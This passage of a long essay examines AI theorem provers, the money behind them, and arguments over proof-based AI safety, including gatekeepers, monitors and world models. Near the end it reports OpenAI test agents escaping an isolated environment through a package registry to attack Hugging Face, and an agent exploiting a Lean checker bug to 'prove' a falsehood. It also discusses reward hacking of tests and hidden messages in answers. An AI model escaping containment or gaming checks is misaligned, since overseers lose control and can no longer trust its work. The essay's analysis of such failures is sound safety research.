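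Training on software itself seems to have helped much more. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) trained a model on more than 400,000 examples of breaking up and completing proofs about code, and then applied reinforcement learning. The model proved 69% of VERINA. It also used a new search method, so we can't credit the whole improvement to training.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, warns that comparisons between generations of models must account for changes in data, tools and computing budgets. Given those confounding changes, there is little measured evidence that formal training improved models' general reasoning. Labs could still have expected that improvement, and in 2022 they had fewer good alternatives.

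### Provers in late 2026

The strongest results on PutnamBench no longer depend on a specially trained prover.

| System | Main approach | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (2025) | Open model trained for Lean | 13.0% |
| AlphaProof (2025) | Reinforcement learning in Lean, plus search | 56.1%, on 189 of the problems |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 (2025) | Specialist system trained with reinforcement learning | 87.9%, on 660 of the problems |
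| Goedel-Architect (2026) | General open model that plans and repairs proofs | 88.8% |
| EasyProver (2026) | General model that directs teams of agents | 99.6% |

Chung and colleagues' system writes a plan of the lemmas (smaller theorems) it needs, then tries to prove them all in parallel. If some fail, it revises the plan. One full run over the 672 problems, without ordinary-language proofs, cost $294 in model use, or about 44 cents per problem. AlphaProof's largest budget, by comparison, was 500 TPU-days per problem.

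Ganguly and colleagues built EasyProver around Anthropic's Fable 5, a general model they did not train further. An agent facing a hard theorem can start other agents to try different ideas or prove lemmas, and those agents can start more. Each agent works separately and reports its results, so failed attempts don't clutter the first agent's context. The hardest proofs used more than 300 agents. EasyProver solved 669 of the 672 PutnamBench problems, and other systems have solved all 672.

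EasyProver also resolved all but three of the 600 NTP4VC conditions, proving 588 and disproving 9. Earlier in the year, other researchers had published results of at most 3%. Ganguly and colleagues did not test Fable 5 with Lean alone, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from their software. These results also don't make formal training obsolete, since a developer can include Lean proofs in a general model's training.

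To find harder tasks, Ganguly and colleagues had AI write short programs in the language Rust, translated them into Lean and generated statements about how they behave. Given 30 minutes for each statement, EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000. It proved 84% of those about edge cases but only 31% of those that set out a program's obligations as an explicit contract. Programs involve details that mathematicians can usually ignore, such as numbers too large for the space reserved for them.

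Formal and informal methods now do equally well in competition mathematics. EasyProver proved Lean versions of all six problems from the 2026 olympiad, and *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports a perfect score for a model from the Chinese company RedNote.

Lean has also become useful in research because it can check more mathematics than people can read. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that AlphaProof Nexus proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences and solved nine Erdős problems at a few hundred dollars each. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic models had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to a larger family of functions. The Lean proof is too long for anyone to check by reading, at 17.4 million lines (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic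 parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

### Could a safety team have used the same checker?

AlphaProof's training is good evidence for the incentives explanation of why labs built provers. Before 2025, Lean let labs create large amounts of reliably correct reasoning without paying people to grade it. If this was the main attraction, we would expect labs to rely less on Lean once they could train models well in ordinary language, as the 2025 olympiad teams did. But Google DeepMind continued its formal work, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* included Lean proofs with a general model's results in October 2026. By then, labs also wanted a way to check finished work.

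The training signal does not explain why labs did this work outside their safety teams. The algorithm is not specific to mathematics competitions, so a safety team could have trained the same prover on the same 80 million statements and then used it on a few specifications that people had written carefully.

The practical obstacle for a safety team was applying a trained prover to real software. Specialist provers did poorly on NTP4VC, which suggests that a prover trained on mathematics would have struggled with this. To fix it, the team would probably have needed a second large collection of problems. AlphaProof's developers could start with a million mathematics problems that people had already written, but no comparable supply of software specifications existed. The safety team would also have had to persuade the lab to commit something like AlphaProof's 180,000 TPU-days. A team interested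 only in mathematics needed the computing too, but it already had the problems and a famous competition to aim for.

Proof checkers could also help safety by making rewards harder to cheat. Labs often train coding models by running tests on their programs, and a model can learn to exploit the tests without writing a correct program. Ganguly and colleagues suggest rewarding models for proofs instead. In their design, one agent writes the specification and another must prove or disprove it as written, so the prover can't choose an easier target. They have not yet trained a model this way.

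Such a reward could make coding models more capable and more trustworthy, but only for tasks with an exact specification. A capability team and a safety team would both have had a reason to want it for those tasks.

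## Money and competition: what theorem proving was rewarded for

When Sam Altman pitched OpenAI to the venture capital firm Sequoia in 2021, his slides mentioned a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a goal. Sequoia's Sonya Huang recalled this while interviewing OpenAI's olympiad team for the firm, and said the goal had seemed really far away. OpenAI did not announce its first olympiad prover until 2022.

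### The race for olympiad gold

Google DeepMind's silver-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024 made gold the obvious next target. Alexander Wei announced on X on 19 July 2025 that OpenAI had reached it, and Google DeepMind announced the same two days later. Only Google had officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), and the organizers certified its result. OpenAI had evaluated its own model on the same problems.

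The timing of OpenAI's announcement caused a quarrel. Harmonic, a start-up that had also taken part, said the olympiad's board had asked participating companies to hold their results until 28 July, according to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*. The forum post *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* says OpenAI announced its result before the closing ceremony, and quotes an olympiad coordinator as saying that the jury and coordinators generally found the company's behaviour "rude and inappropriate".

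OpenAI's Noam Brown disputed this. In a statement that Willison reproduces, Brown said OpenAI had waited until after the award ceremony, as a board member had asked, and posted at about 1 a.m. in California, or 6 p.m. in eastern Australia. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* also puts the post just after the ceremony. Since OpenAI had not entered, it may never have received the request to wait until the 28th. Demis Hassabis said Google DeepMind had held back out of respect for the board's original request. After OpenAI's post, Google DeepMind brought its announcement forward by a week, with permission.

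Waiting another week would have made no difference to the science, so the hurry suggests that both companies valued the publicity, which fits the incentives explanation. But the olympiad gives no extra points for a machine-checked proof. Both labs' models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, while Harmonic's model, Aristotle, solved five of the six problems in Lean. The contest helps explain why labs trained models on mathematics, but not why some used a proof assistant to do it.

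### Companies that sell proofs

Frontier labs don't publish what they spend on provers, but specialist companies announce how much they raise, which gives some idea of what investors think the technology is worth.

| Company | Money raised | What it sells | Link to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | $75m (September 2024), $100m (July 2025), $120m (November 2025) | Mathematics at first, now also verified software and chip designs | Fewer hallucinations |
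| Axiom | $64m (October 2025), $200m (March 2026) | Mathematics at first, now also verified software | Safety of AI-written code |
| Theorem | $6m (January 2026) | Verified software | Human oversight of AI-written code |
| Midas | $10m (February 2026) | Verification of AI systems | Reliable and secure AI |
| Math Inc. | $15m (March 2026) | Formalized mathematics and verified software | An investor mentions alignment |
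| &Truth | $70m (October 2026) | Verified software | Says that AI-safety leaders invested |
| Sequent | $2.2m (November 2026) | Verified software, first for cryptocurrency | Founded partly by a former safety researcher |

Harmonic's co-founder Vlad Tenev also runs the share-trading company Robinhood. Sacra, a site that analyses private companies, reports that investors valued Harmonic at $325 million in September 2024, in a round led by Sequoia. Fourteen months later the figure was $1.45 billion. Harmonic's *Announcing Our Series C Funding As We Build Momentum Towards Mathematical Superintelligence* advertised Aristotle's olympiad result. Axios' *Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic* (2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia joined that round in January 2026.

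Axiom's value rose faster. It was worth $300 million in October 2025, when SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Axiom gets $64M to develop new knowledge with advanced mathematics* (2025) described its planned product as an "AI mathematician". Five months later it was worth $1.6 billion and its pitch had changed, judging by the title of SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026). It also kept working on mathematics, and Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) covered its results that May.

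Theorem is much smaller. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that backed it, lists a team of four, and Startup Intros dates its only funding round to 29 January 2026. In VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship*, Theorem's founders warn of an "oversight gap" because AI writes code faster than people can review it. Co-founder Jason Gross said he would not know how to review 60,000 lines of code. Midas (2026) put more emphasis on its founders' prizes, announcing that 11 medallists from the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics had formed the company.

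The only published figure for Math Inc. comes from a start-up database, VCBacked's *Math*. Math Inc.'s *Completing the Formal Proof of Higher-Dimensional Sphere Packing* (2026) thanks DARPA, the US military's research agency, for help from its expMath program. In *Why We Invested in Math Inc*, Dahme compares the company to Cadence, whose software checks chip designs before manufacture. He spends most of the essay on finance, infrastructure and defence, and mentions alignment in one sentence.

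Some companies make safety more prominent. Morph Labs, Christian Szegedy's former company, built the prover Trinity and promised "trustless alignment", in which people could check an AI's outputs independently and so would not need to trust it. *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, a newsletter, suggests that the company was linking two meanings of verification: checking answers to train a model, and type checking a proof. &Truth, a public benefit corporation, said its investors included leaders in AI safety. But Kim (2026), in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*, points out that it named none of them and gave no benchmark results for its claim to make verification thousands of times faster.

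Sequent's chief technology officer, Ramana Kumar, worked on a verified compiler before joining DeepMind's safety team. *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent to mathematically prove code safe* (Dina, 2026) traces his return to proofs to July 2023, when attackers used a bug in the compiler for Vyper, a cryptocurrency programming language, to take more than $60 million. Kumar offered to help prove the compiler correct, and that work grew into Sequent. The company's first paying customer is Curve, an exchange that the attack had hit. Sequent's AI searches for proofs, and an older proof assistant called HOL4 checks them.

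Kumar, one of the few people with experience in both fields, did eventually combine them, with $2.2 million and a customer who knew what a bug could cost. But the new work is about ordinary software and doesn't show that a prover would have helped with the problems Kumar studied at DeepMind.

### Demand for secure software

The rounds in the table add up to about $662 million. Harmonic and Axiom raised $359 million of this before 2026, when both mainly promised better mathematics. Companies raised the other $303 million in 2026, by which time all of them were selling verification of software or AI systems. Investors had clearly become interested in this new use for provers. But about two-thirds of the 2026 money went to Axiom, whose success in mathematics may have attracted investors as much as the new market did.

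Harmonic had raised all its money before it made software central to its business. In October 2026 it extended Aristotle to programs in C and chip designs in Verilog, as KSL's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* reports. Researchers had recently used the technology to find critical bugs in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Harmonic's product page, *Aristotle*, now has the heading "Code, proven correct".

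Dahme thinks one reason for the change is that olympiad-style proving is increasingly easy to reproduce, so a good benchmark score no longer gives a company much of an advantage. AI had also increased the need for secure software. *Autoformalization is Required for Sovereignty*, an essay by another Math Inc. investor, argues that all open-source software needs rewriting "in the wake of Mythos", an Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws. Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* describes verification as a way to cope with large amounts of poor AI-written code. Dahme concedes that no general rule requires anyone to verify software, and calls a future norm of verification the "central bet".

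The companies tend to start with problems where somebody can already state the rules. One of Sequent's examples is that no user may withdraw more than their balance. Pramaana Labs uses Lean to check answers about tax and medicine, after first rewriting the tax code or a clinical protocol in a formal language (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The tax code is intricate, but it is already written down, whereas nobody has written down all the harms a powerful AI system should avoid.

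### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The main public funder of proof-based AI safety is the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which set aside £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, lead author on the guaranteed safe AI proposal. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) called proof an underexplored foundation for checking AI and reported that fewer than 0.4% of papers at leading AI conferences mentioned mathematical proof or similar methods.

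The programme began in mid-2024 and had three parts. The first would build tools for describing systems, stating safety requirements and checking proofs. The second would develop the machine learning needed to use those tools, and the third would apply the results in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. The larger aim was to persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that could verify the AI's safety.

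For the machine-learning part, ARIA planned to grant £18 million, about 30% of the whole budget, to one organization. Its *TA2 Phase 1 programme solicitation call* (2025) invited new teams, or existing organizations that wanted to create a non-profit, and required strict governance and security. ARIA offered up to five teams funding to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

ARIA never awarded the grant. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the capabilities he had wanted to fund would probably arrive without ARIA's help. He already thought it more likely than not that no team would win. He mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked why they didn't just stop, and the chief executive soon agreed.

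Ammann, who had become programme director, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. ARIA moved the £18 million into the tools and made cybersecurity the first application. It also stopped expecting countries to agree on gatekeepers in time, and turned to making society more resilient. ARIA now invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles, while a separate team tries to break it (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*, programme web page).

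ARIA also wanted frontier labs to use its tools. Dalrymple said the labs were eager for difficult new training tasks, and that a proof checker would give their models feedback that was harder to cheat than ordinary tests. AlphaProof's developers had got the same benefit from Lean, but the tasks Dalrymple proposed would come from security.

### Comparing the sums

ARIA's £59 million covers about three and a half years, or roughly £17 million a year (about $22 million at $1.30 to the pound). The companies in the table raised $662 million between September 2024 and November 2026, or about $290 million a year, 13 times as much. This exaggerates the difference in spending, because companies don't spend all their money in the year they raise it. If they spread it over five years, they would spend about $130 million a year, still six times ARIA's figure.

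The companies also had more funders. Harmonic's last round alone had at least six investors, including Nvidia, so it could survive one of them losing interest. ARIA, by contrast, cancelled its entire machine-learning plan after a few conversations. This may have been the right decision, but it left the field without the one large non-profit team that ARIA had meant to create.

Cost alone probably didn't rule out a safety-focused prover by 2025. AlphaProof used 180,000 TPU-days, or about 4.3 million chip-hours, which would cost less than $9 million at an illustrative $2 an hour. ARIA's cancelled grant was worth about $23 million, though it would also have had to cover salaries and research into how to train the system. Team size was no obvious barrier either. OpenAI's 2025 olympiad team had three members, although they could use the whole company's infrastructure.

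### Why safety teams did not borrow the provers

A safety team can use a prover its lab has already trained for little more than the cost of running it. Rewards for mathematics should therefore have made proof-based safety work cheaper. ARIA made a similar calculation when it decided to rely on other people's models. Medals and investment can explain who paid for the provers, but not why safety teams didn't use them.

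Besides a prover, a safety team would have needed specifications, models of the surrounding system and people who could check both. Until 2026, investors and olympiad organizers offered little reward for that work. ARIA did pay for it, which fits the explanation that labs neglected it because of commercial incentives. But labs would also have neglected it if they thought such specifications were impossible to write.

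ARIA's change of plan suggests that a lack of rewards only partly explains why labs did not run theorem proving as safety research. ARIA had public money and no product to sell, but still moved towards software security. Dalrymple said it did so because AI might transform society sooner than he had expected, and work on information technology would produce results quickly. A safety team inside a lab could have made the same choice once AI had made software proofs practical.

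## The technical arguments over whether better theorem provers make AI safer

The case for theorem provers as safety tools rests on the fact that a proof can be very hard to find and still be easy to check. If that lets people rely on the work of a dangerous AI system, then the labs' provers were useful for safety, whatever their builders called them. Critics agree that a proof can be easier to check than to find, but they doubt that anyone can express the things people fear most from AI as theorems.

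### Trusting the proof and not the prover

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, made the boldest case that better theorem provers make AI safer. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro is a computer scientist who wrote early warnings about AI systems that resist being switched off. They argued that even a superintelligent AI cannot prove a false theorem, so people could let a hostile AI propose actions as long as each came with a proof that the action obeyed their rules.

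In Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, a person writes a specification, and an AI writes a program together with a proof that the program meets it. The hardware checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid. They imagined computer chips, drones and DNA-synthesis machines that all worked this way. They expected neural networks to discover the algorithms and search for the proofs, but most of the programs themselves would not be neural networks, whose workings they considered too messy to verify.

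In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) said that a checker for Metamath, the system GPT-f used, takes only 350 lines of Python, which a person can read in full.

Tegmark and Omohundro counted provers that OpenAI and Meta had already built among the foundations of this safety plan. They cited OpenAI's GPT-f, which proved 56.5% of Metamath theorems, and Meta's HyperTree Proof Search, which proved 82.6%.

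Dalrymple and colleagues proposed training a prover specifically for safety, to avoid using a dangerous AI to write the proofs. The prover would interact only with a proof assistant and add to a library of formal facts. It would read mathematics and computer science but learn little about the outside world. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind was already developing, came fairly close to this design. The strongest provers of late 2026 are not close to it, because they are general models that know a great deal about people and computers. A checker still protects users from their false proofs, but nobody can still rely on the prover knowing little about the outside world.

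Dalrymple observed in 2023 that the major labs' approaches to safety did not target "any proof-like guarantees". He cited OpenAI's announcement of its Superalignment team, a post about the strategy of DeepMind's alignment team, and Anthropic's statement of its views on safety. He accepted that formally verifying a fully general AI might be impossible. He hoped instead to use such an AI to develop exact descriptions of particular problems, and then solutions that people could certify.

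### An example: a tool that writes to one folder

Suppose an AI agent can save files only by calling a small program, and its developers want to be sure that the program never changes anything outside one folder. The program might look like this:

```
write(name, text):
    path = resolve("/project/" + name)
    if path starts with "/project/":
        save text at path
    else:
        refuse
```

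The `resolve` step turns a path with shortcuts into a plain one. If the agent asks for the name `../secrets/key`, in which the two dots mean "go up one folder", the path becomes `/secrets/key` and the program refuses. The specification is:

```
for every name, every text and every file f:
    if write(name, text) changes f, then f is inside /project/
```

The proof has two cases. If the path fails the test, the program changes nothing. If it passes, the program changes only the file at that path, which the test has shown is inside the folder. This covers every possible name without trying any. It also covers any number of calls, because no file outside the folder has changed before the first call and no call can change one. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains that proofs of safety usually rely on an invariant like this, a property that holds at the start and that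 no step can break.

The specification allows the agent to save any text, so the theorem is true whether the agent saves a shopping list or a program that deletes a company's customer records. If another program runs everything in the folder overnight, the records disappear and the theorem is still true. A better prover could find the proof faster, or prove the same thing about a much larger program, but no proof of this theorem can rule out a harmful file.

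The developers could add more rules. They could state "No program runs a file from this folder" exactly and try to prove it by modelling the rest of the computer. The rule "No file misleads its reader" is inexact because it depends on what the reader knows and believes.

The developers' model of the computer might also be wrong. Many file systems allow links, which look like files in one folder but lead to files in another. If the developers left links out of the model, the proof would be valid, but the real program could still write outside the folder. A better prover would not reveal the omission, because it would work from the same model.

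### The weights of a large model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at Anthropic, argued the other side in a short talk in October 2024, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a tool that looks for bugs by running programs on many generated inputs. He said that he liked formal verification and considered it an important part of a portfolio of safety methods, but he objected to papers that claimed too much for it.

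His first objection was scale, a problem DeepMind's verification team had acknowledged in 2019. Even a small language model has a few billion weights, far too many for formal tools to analyze. Computers also round the numbers they store, so a proof based on exact values may not apply to the real model.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal for guaranteed safe AI, largely accepted this objection in her early 2025 essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Omohundro commented under the essay that verifying the weights of systems like transformers was unlikely to be practical. Both said they were not proposing to do that, but wanted a gatekeeper between the model and the world that would check each proposed action and its proof before allowing the action.

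So people on both sides thought that better theorem provers would not let anyone verify a frontier model's weights in the foreseeable future. The defenders' agreement supports the mismatch explanation more strongly than a critic's opinion would, because the defenders had a strong incentive to claim otherwise.

### Proving facts about very small transformers

A few safety researchers did try to prove facts about transformers, starting with tiny ones. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one layer and about 8,300 parameters, estimated from the sizes of its components. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

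The network has only 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, so a computer can prove its exact accuracy by trying them all. Trying them all quickly becomes impossible with longer inputs or larger vocabularies. The researchers wanted to know whether understanding how a network works could make the proof shorter.

The researchers first worked out what the networks had learned. A transformer assigns an amount of attention to each part of its input. In these networks, each increase of one in a number multiplied its attention by about 3.4, so the number 43 got about 40 times as much attention as the number 40. The network then copied the number that received the most attention.

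The researchers used this explanation to design 102 proof strategies. Each consisted of a program that calculates a lower bound on a network's accuracy and a mathematical argument that the true accuracy can't be below it. The table shows four of them, with results averaged over the 151 networks.

| Strategy | Approximate number of calculations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
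| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation of the network | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up effects | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy depends on a mathematical result showing that if one of these networks answers correctly on certain simple inputs, it must also answer correctly on the more varied inputs that combine them. This reduced the calculation by a factor of about four million and lowered the proved accuracy by less than five percentage points, while shorter proofs lowered it by much more.

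The proofs lost accuracy because a proof has to allow for the worst case in anything the explanation leaves out. In the component that compares numbers, one pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next, and keeping only that pattern caused little error. But the component is a product of several tables of numbers, and when the researchers simplified each table separately, they had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The limit on the total error became orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

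Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in a real network. If they are right, better provers would not remove this obstacle, because a prover can find a short proof that people have missed but not one that doesn't exist. The researchers suggest settling for estimates of typical behavior, which would give up the worst-case guarantee.

The experiment showed that proofs can measure understanding. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be stronger when the explanation matched the network more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) discusses using the method to judge explanations, since a good one should yield a strong guarantee from a short proof.

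The first networks lacked MLPs, layers that most transformers contain and that hold a large share of their parameters. A follow-up paper, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), studied networks with MLPs that learn clock arithmetic (on a 12-hour clock, 10 + 5 = 3). Earlier researchers had explained most of such a network but treated its MLP as a black box. The new paper explains the MLP as performing a kind of numerical integration and supports the explanation with a formal proof. More recently, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has sought provable guarantees for software that automatically finds circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. A programmer could write the task in each of the first two papers in one line of code.

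The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit safety organization, funded the 2024 experiment. Jason Gross, who led it, later co-founded Theorem, the start-up that verifies ordinary software. He moved from networks, where proofs were hard to scale, to programs, where they were becoming easier to produce, though his career is only one example.

### The world model

Hatfield-Dodds's second objection was that a world model only moves the problem, because developers who prove a system safe according to the model still have to convince everyone that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

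Engineers formally verified the lander's software before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, according to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024). The proof covered bugs in the code but not the parachute, the weather or a faulty transistor. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

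Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection. They replied that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. It can also include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and someone has proved that a system obeys a rule for n steps according to the model. Then:

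```
probability that the rule holds in reality ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ
```

If ε, the maximum chance of failure at each step, is 0.1%, the guaranteed chance of no failure is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. A better prover can supply the proof for more steps, but only better evidence about the world can reduce ε.

Dickson also accused advocates of promising a failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that the approach does not require a zero failure rate, and the definition from Dalrymple and colleagues allows limits on the probability of harm.

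Ammann argued in the 2025 essay that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, a model might predict only that a machine's temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and be right without predicting the exact temperature. A monitor could compare the running system with the model and hand control to a simpler backup system if the two didn't match. The verifier would then only have to show that, for the next couple of steps, the backup could still recover. Guarantees over short periods, which Dickson had treated as a weakness, might be enough in this design.

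A critic (evidently Hatfield-Dodds, since other readers there call him Zac) replied in the comments on Ammann's essay that monitoring was an excellent idea, but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This goes too far, because the monitor would test the proof's assumptions, not the proof itself. But the design resembles ordinary safety engineering with proofs added, and the word "guaranteed" suggests something stronger.

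The sharpest disagreement was about DNA synthesis. Tegmark and Omohundro had written that synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving a sequence harmless to humans, which he thought would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson pointed out that a leading simulation in 2022 had covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

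Omohundro replied in the same discussion that he and Tegmark had meant something much simpler. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would provably make no others. A theorem prover could help prove that the machine kept to the list, but the board would still have to decide which sequences were harmful. The critics had a basis for the stronger claim, though, because the 2023 paper also described design software that would produce only molecules "provably safe for humans".

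Ammann suggested a more ambitious check of whether any protein made by a virus could help it enter a human cell. The check would block some useful gene therapies as well as dangerous viruses, and Ammann conceded that the full plan was beyond current abilities. The check also covers only one route to harm, since someone could, as Dickson notes, insert a dangerous sequence directly into a human cell's DNA.

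A formal model can be wrong even when everything it describes is software. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They got out through a package registry, a service for downloading software. Kang and Kim explain that OpenAI's tests had treated the registry only as a way to fetch packages, but the agents could also make it send other requests. They argue that a proof based on the same assumption would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

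### The specification

Dalrymple and colleagues discussed the difficulty of writing specifications at length, using the example of a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. An easier measure that usually correlates with harm might stop doing so once a powerful system optimized for it.

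The paper ranks specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which captures everything people want in every situation. The folder rule would be at level 3, for limited properties that someone can write by hand. The paper's other examples at the easy end include a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials.

In reply to critics, Ammann conceded that she did not think the approach suited chatbots, because language is too open-ended. She recommended it for electricity grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well. One commenter, who had studied program synthesis, asked what share of economically valuable work involves such systems, but nobody in the discussion gave a figure.

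Ammann also proposed a way to stop an AI from hiding something harmful inside a correct answer. The AI would have to prove that its answer is the only one that meets the specification. It could then give that answer or refuse, but could not choose among answers to send a hidden message. This would work in the folder example if the file had to contain a given list of names in alphabetical order, but not for an essay, because many different essays could meet the same specification.

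### Verified tools and safety research

Some advocates want to use AI mainly to write verified software. Hatfield-Dodds supported this but denied that it could replace work on the safety of AI itself. He expected companies to keep using machine learning because it would continue to outperform hand-written rules at many tasks. He also thought people would quickly turn any powerful tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer.

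Omohundro replied under Ammann's essay that nobody needed to give up machine learning, because an AI could use any method to find a solution as long as it also supplied a proof. Tegmark hoped to go further and extract what a network had learned. In an experiment he described in the 2023 talk, he and a colleague trained a network to add binary numbers, automatically converted what it had learned into Python, and proved the program correct for numbers of any length. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) conjectured that more intelligent networks would be able to express a larger share of their knowledge this way. The addition experiment is weak evidence for that, because people already knew the algorithm.

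The two sides also disagreed about what counts as safety research. A commenter on Ammann's essay wrote that better software security would be great but was "not really an AI safety agenda", then added that it could be part of one. Another replied that a safe and powerful AI would be little help if somebody stole a copy and used it for other purposes. The second commenter's view implies that a lab that used its prover to secure its own computers would be doing safety research.

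### What a better prover changes

The objection that has weakened most is that proofs about ordinary software take too much work. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues described such proofs as a very heavy burden that required specialists. By November 2025, Tegmark reported that AI's success rate at proving existing programs correct had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When the AI had to write the program as well, it succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

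| What a guarantee depends on | How a better prover helps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A proof about ordinary software | Finds proofs faster and for larger programs | Cases in which no proof exists |
| A proof about a large network | Finds short proofs that people missed | Behaviour with no short explanation |
| The specification | Exposes contradictions and odd consequences | Whether the rule is what people want |
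| The world model | Works out what the model implies | Whether the model fits the world |
| The physical machine | Proves that its design is correct | Whether the machine matches the design |
| The proof checker | Helps to find its bugs | Whether any bugs remain |

More capable AI is also good at finding bugs in proof checkers, including Lean's kernel. Kang and Kim write that an OpenAI agent used one of these bugs to produce "proofs" of a false statement. The claim that no AI can prove a falsehood therefore holds only if the checker is sound.

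Dickson asked how a buyer would know that the physical machine in front of them was the one described in the proof. Ammann suggested cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware. These precautions are useful, but somebody has to build and inspect them.

AI may also help with specifications and world models. Dalrymple and colleagues expected it to suggest rules, criticize them and find cases where two versions differ. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but saw much less evidence that it would help with modelling. His doubt looks weaker now that the best provers are general models, which can do both.

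However, an untrustworthy AI that writes both the specification and the proof can choose a weak specification and give a valid proof that the system meets it. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore wanted people to stay in charge of specifications, with AI assisting, and Ammann wanted people to be able to audit the world models. Both plans limit how much of the work AI can take over, however good it becomes at finding proofs.

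### Personal opinions and lab strategy

Hatfield-Dodds stressed that he was not speaking for his employer. In the comment that is evidently his, he added that he had attended the workshop where researchers drafted the paper on guaranteed safe AI, and that they had offered him co-authorship. So at least one Anthropic researcher knew the proposal well and rejected its central claims. The strategy explanation predicts this kind of technical judgment, but no public source shows that it influenced where Anthropic or any other lab put its theorem-proving work. The talk also came four years after GPT-f and two years after work on AlphaProof began.

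The views of the other people in the debate are even weaker evidence about the labs' decisions, because Tegmark, Omohundro, Dalrymple and Ammann worked at a university, non-profit groups or ARIA. The paper on guaranteed safe AI had 17 authors, and only Christian Szegedy, at x.AI, gave a frontier lab as his affiliation. The proposal had little visible support inside the labs, although employees may have had reasons other than disagreement for not signing it.

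Dalrymple's remark comes closest to describing the labs' strategy, because it concerns their published plans. Those plans show which methods the safety teams emphasized in 2023, but not whether anyone had considered proofs and rejected them. All three plans also appeared after OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind had started their theorem-proving projects. Dalrymple was arguing for funding for a neglected field, so he had a reason to emphasize the gap.

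The technical arguments are more informative than the speakers' jobs. They support the mismatch explanation for safety teams concerned with a large language model's goals, but not for teams that could have used theorem provers to secure ordinary software, a use Hatfield-Dodds himself supported.

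## The software proofs of 2026: who made them and what they cover

In 2022, a safety team would have needed years of specialist work to prove an ordinary program secure. By late 2026, AI agents could do most of that work in weeks. If the amount of expert work required had kept safety researchers from using theorem provers, labs should have begun using them for safety once agents could do most of it. Two large projects from that autumn, one at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind, let us check this.

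Estimates of how much labor AI saves depend on the task. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) estimates a roughly 20- to 40-fold reduction for a set of security programs that AI coding agents wrote and proved correct in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for verification. Theorem's *lf-lean* reports a 350-fold speed-up over manual work for translating Rocq code into Lean and verifying the translations. A 20-fold reduction would cut the 20 person-years that experts spent on seL4 to one.

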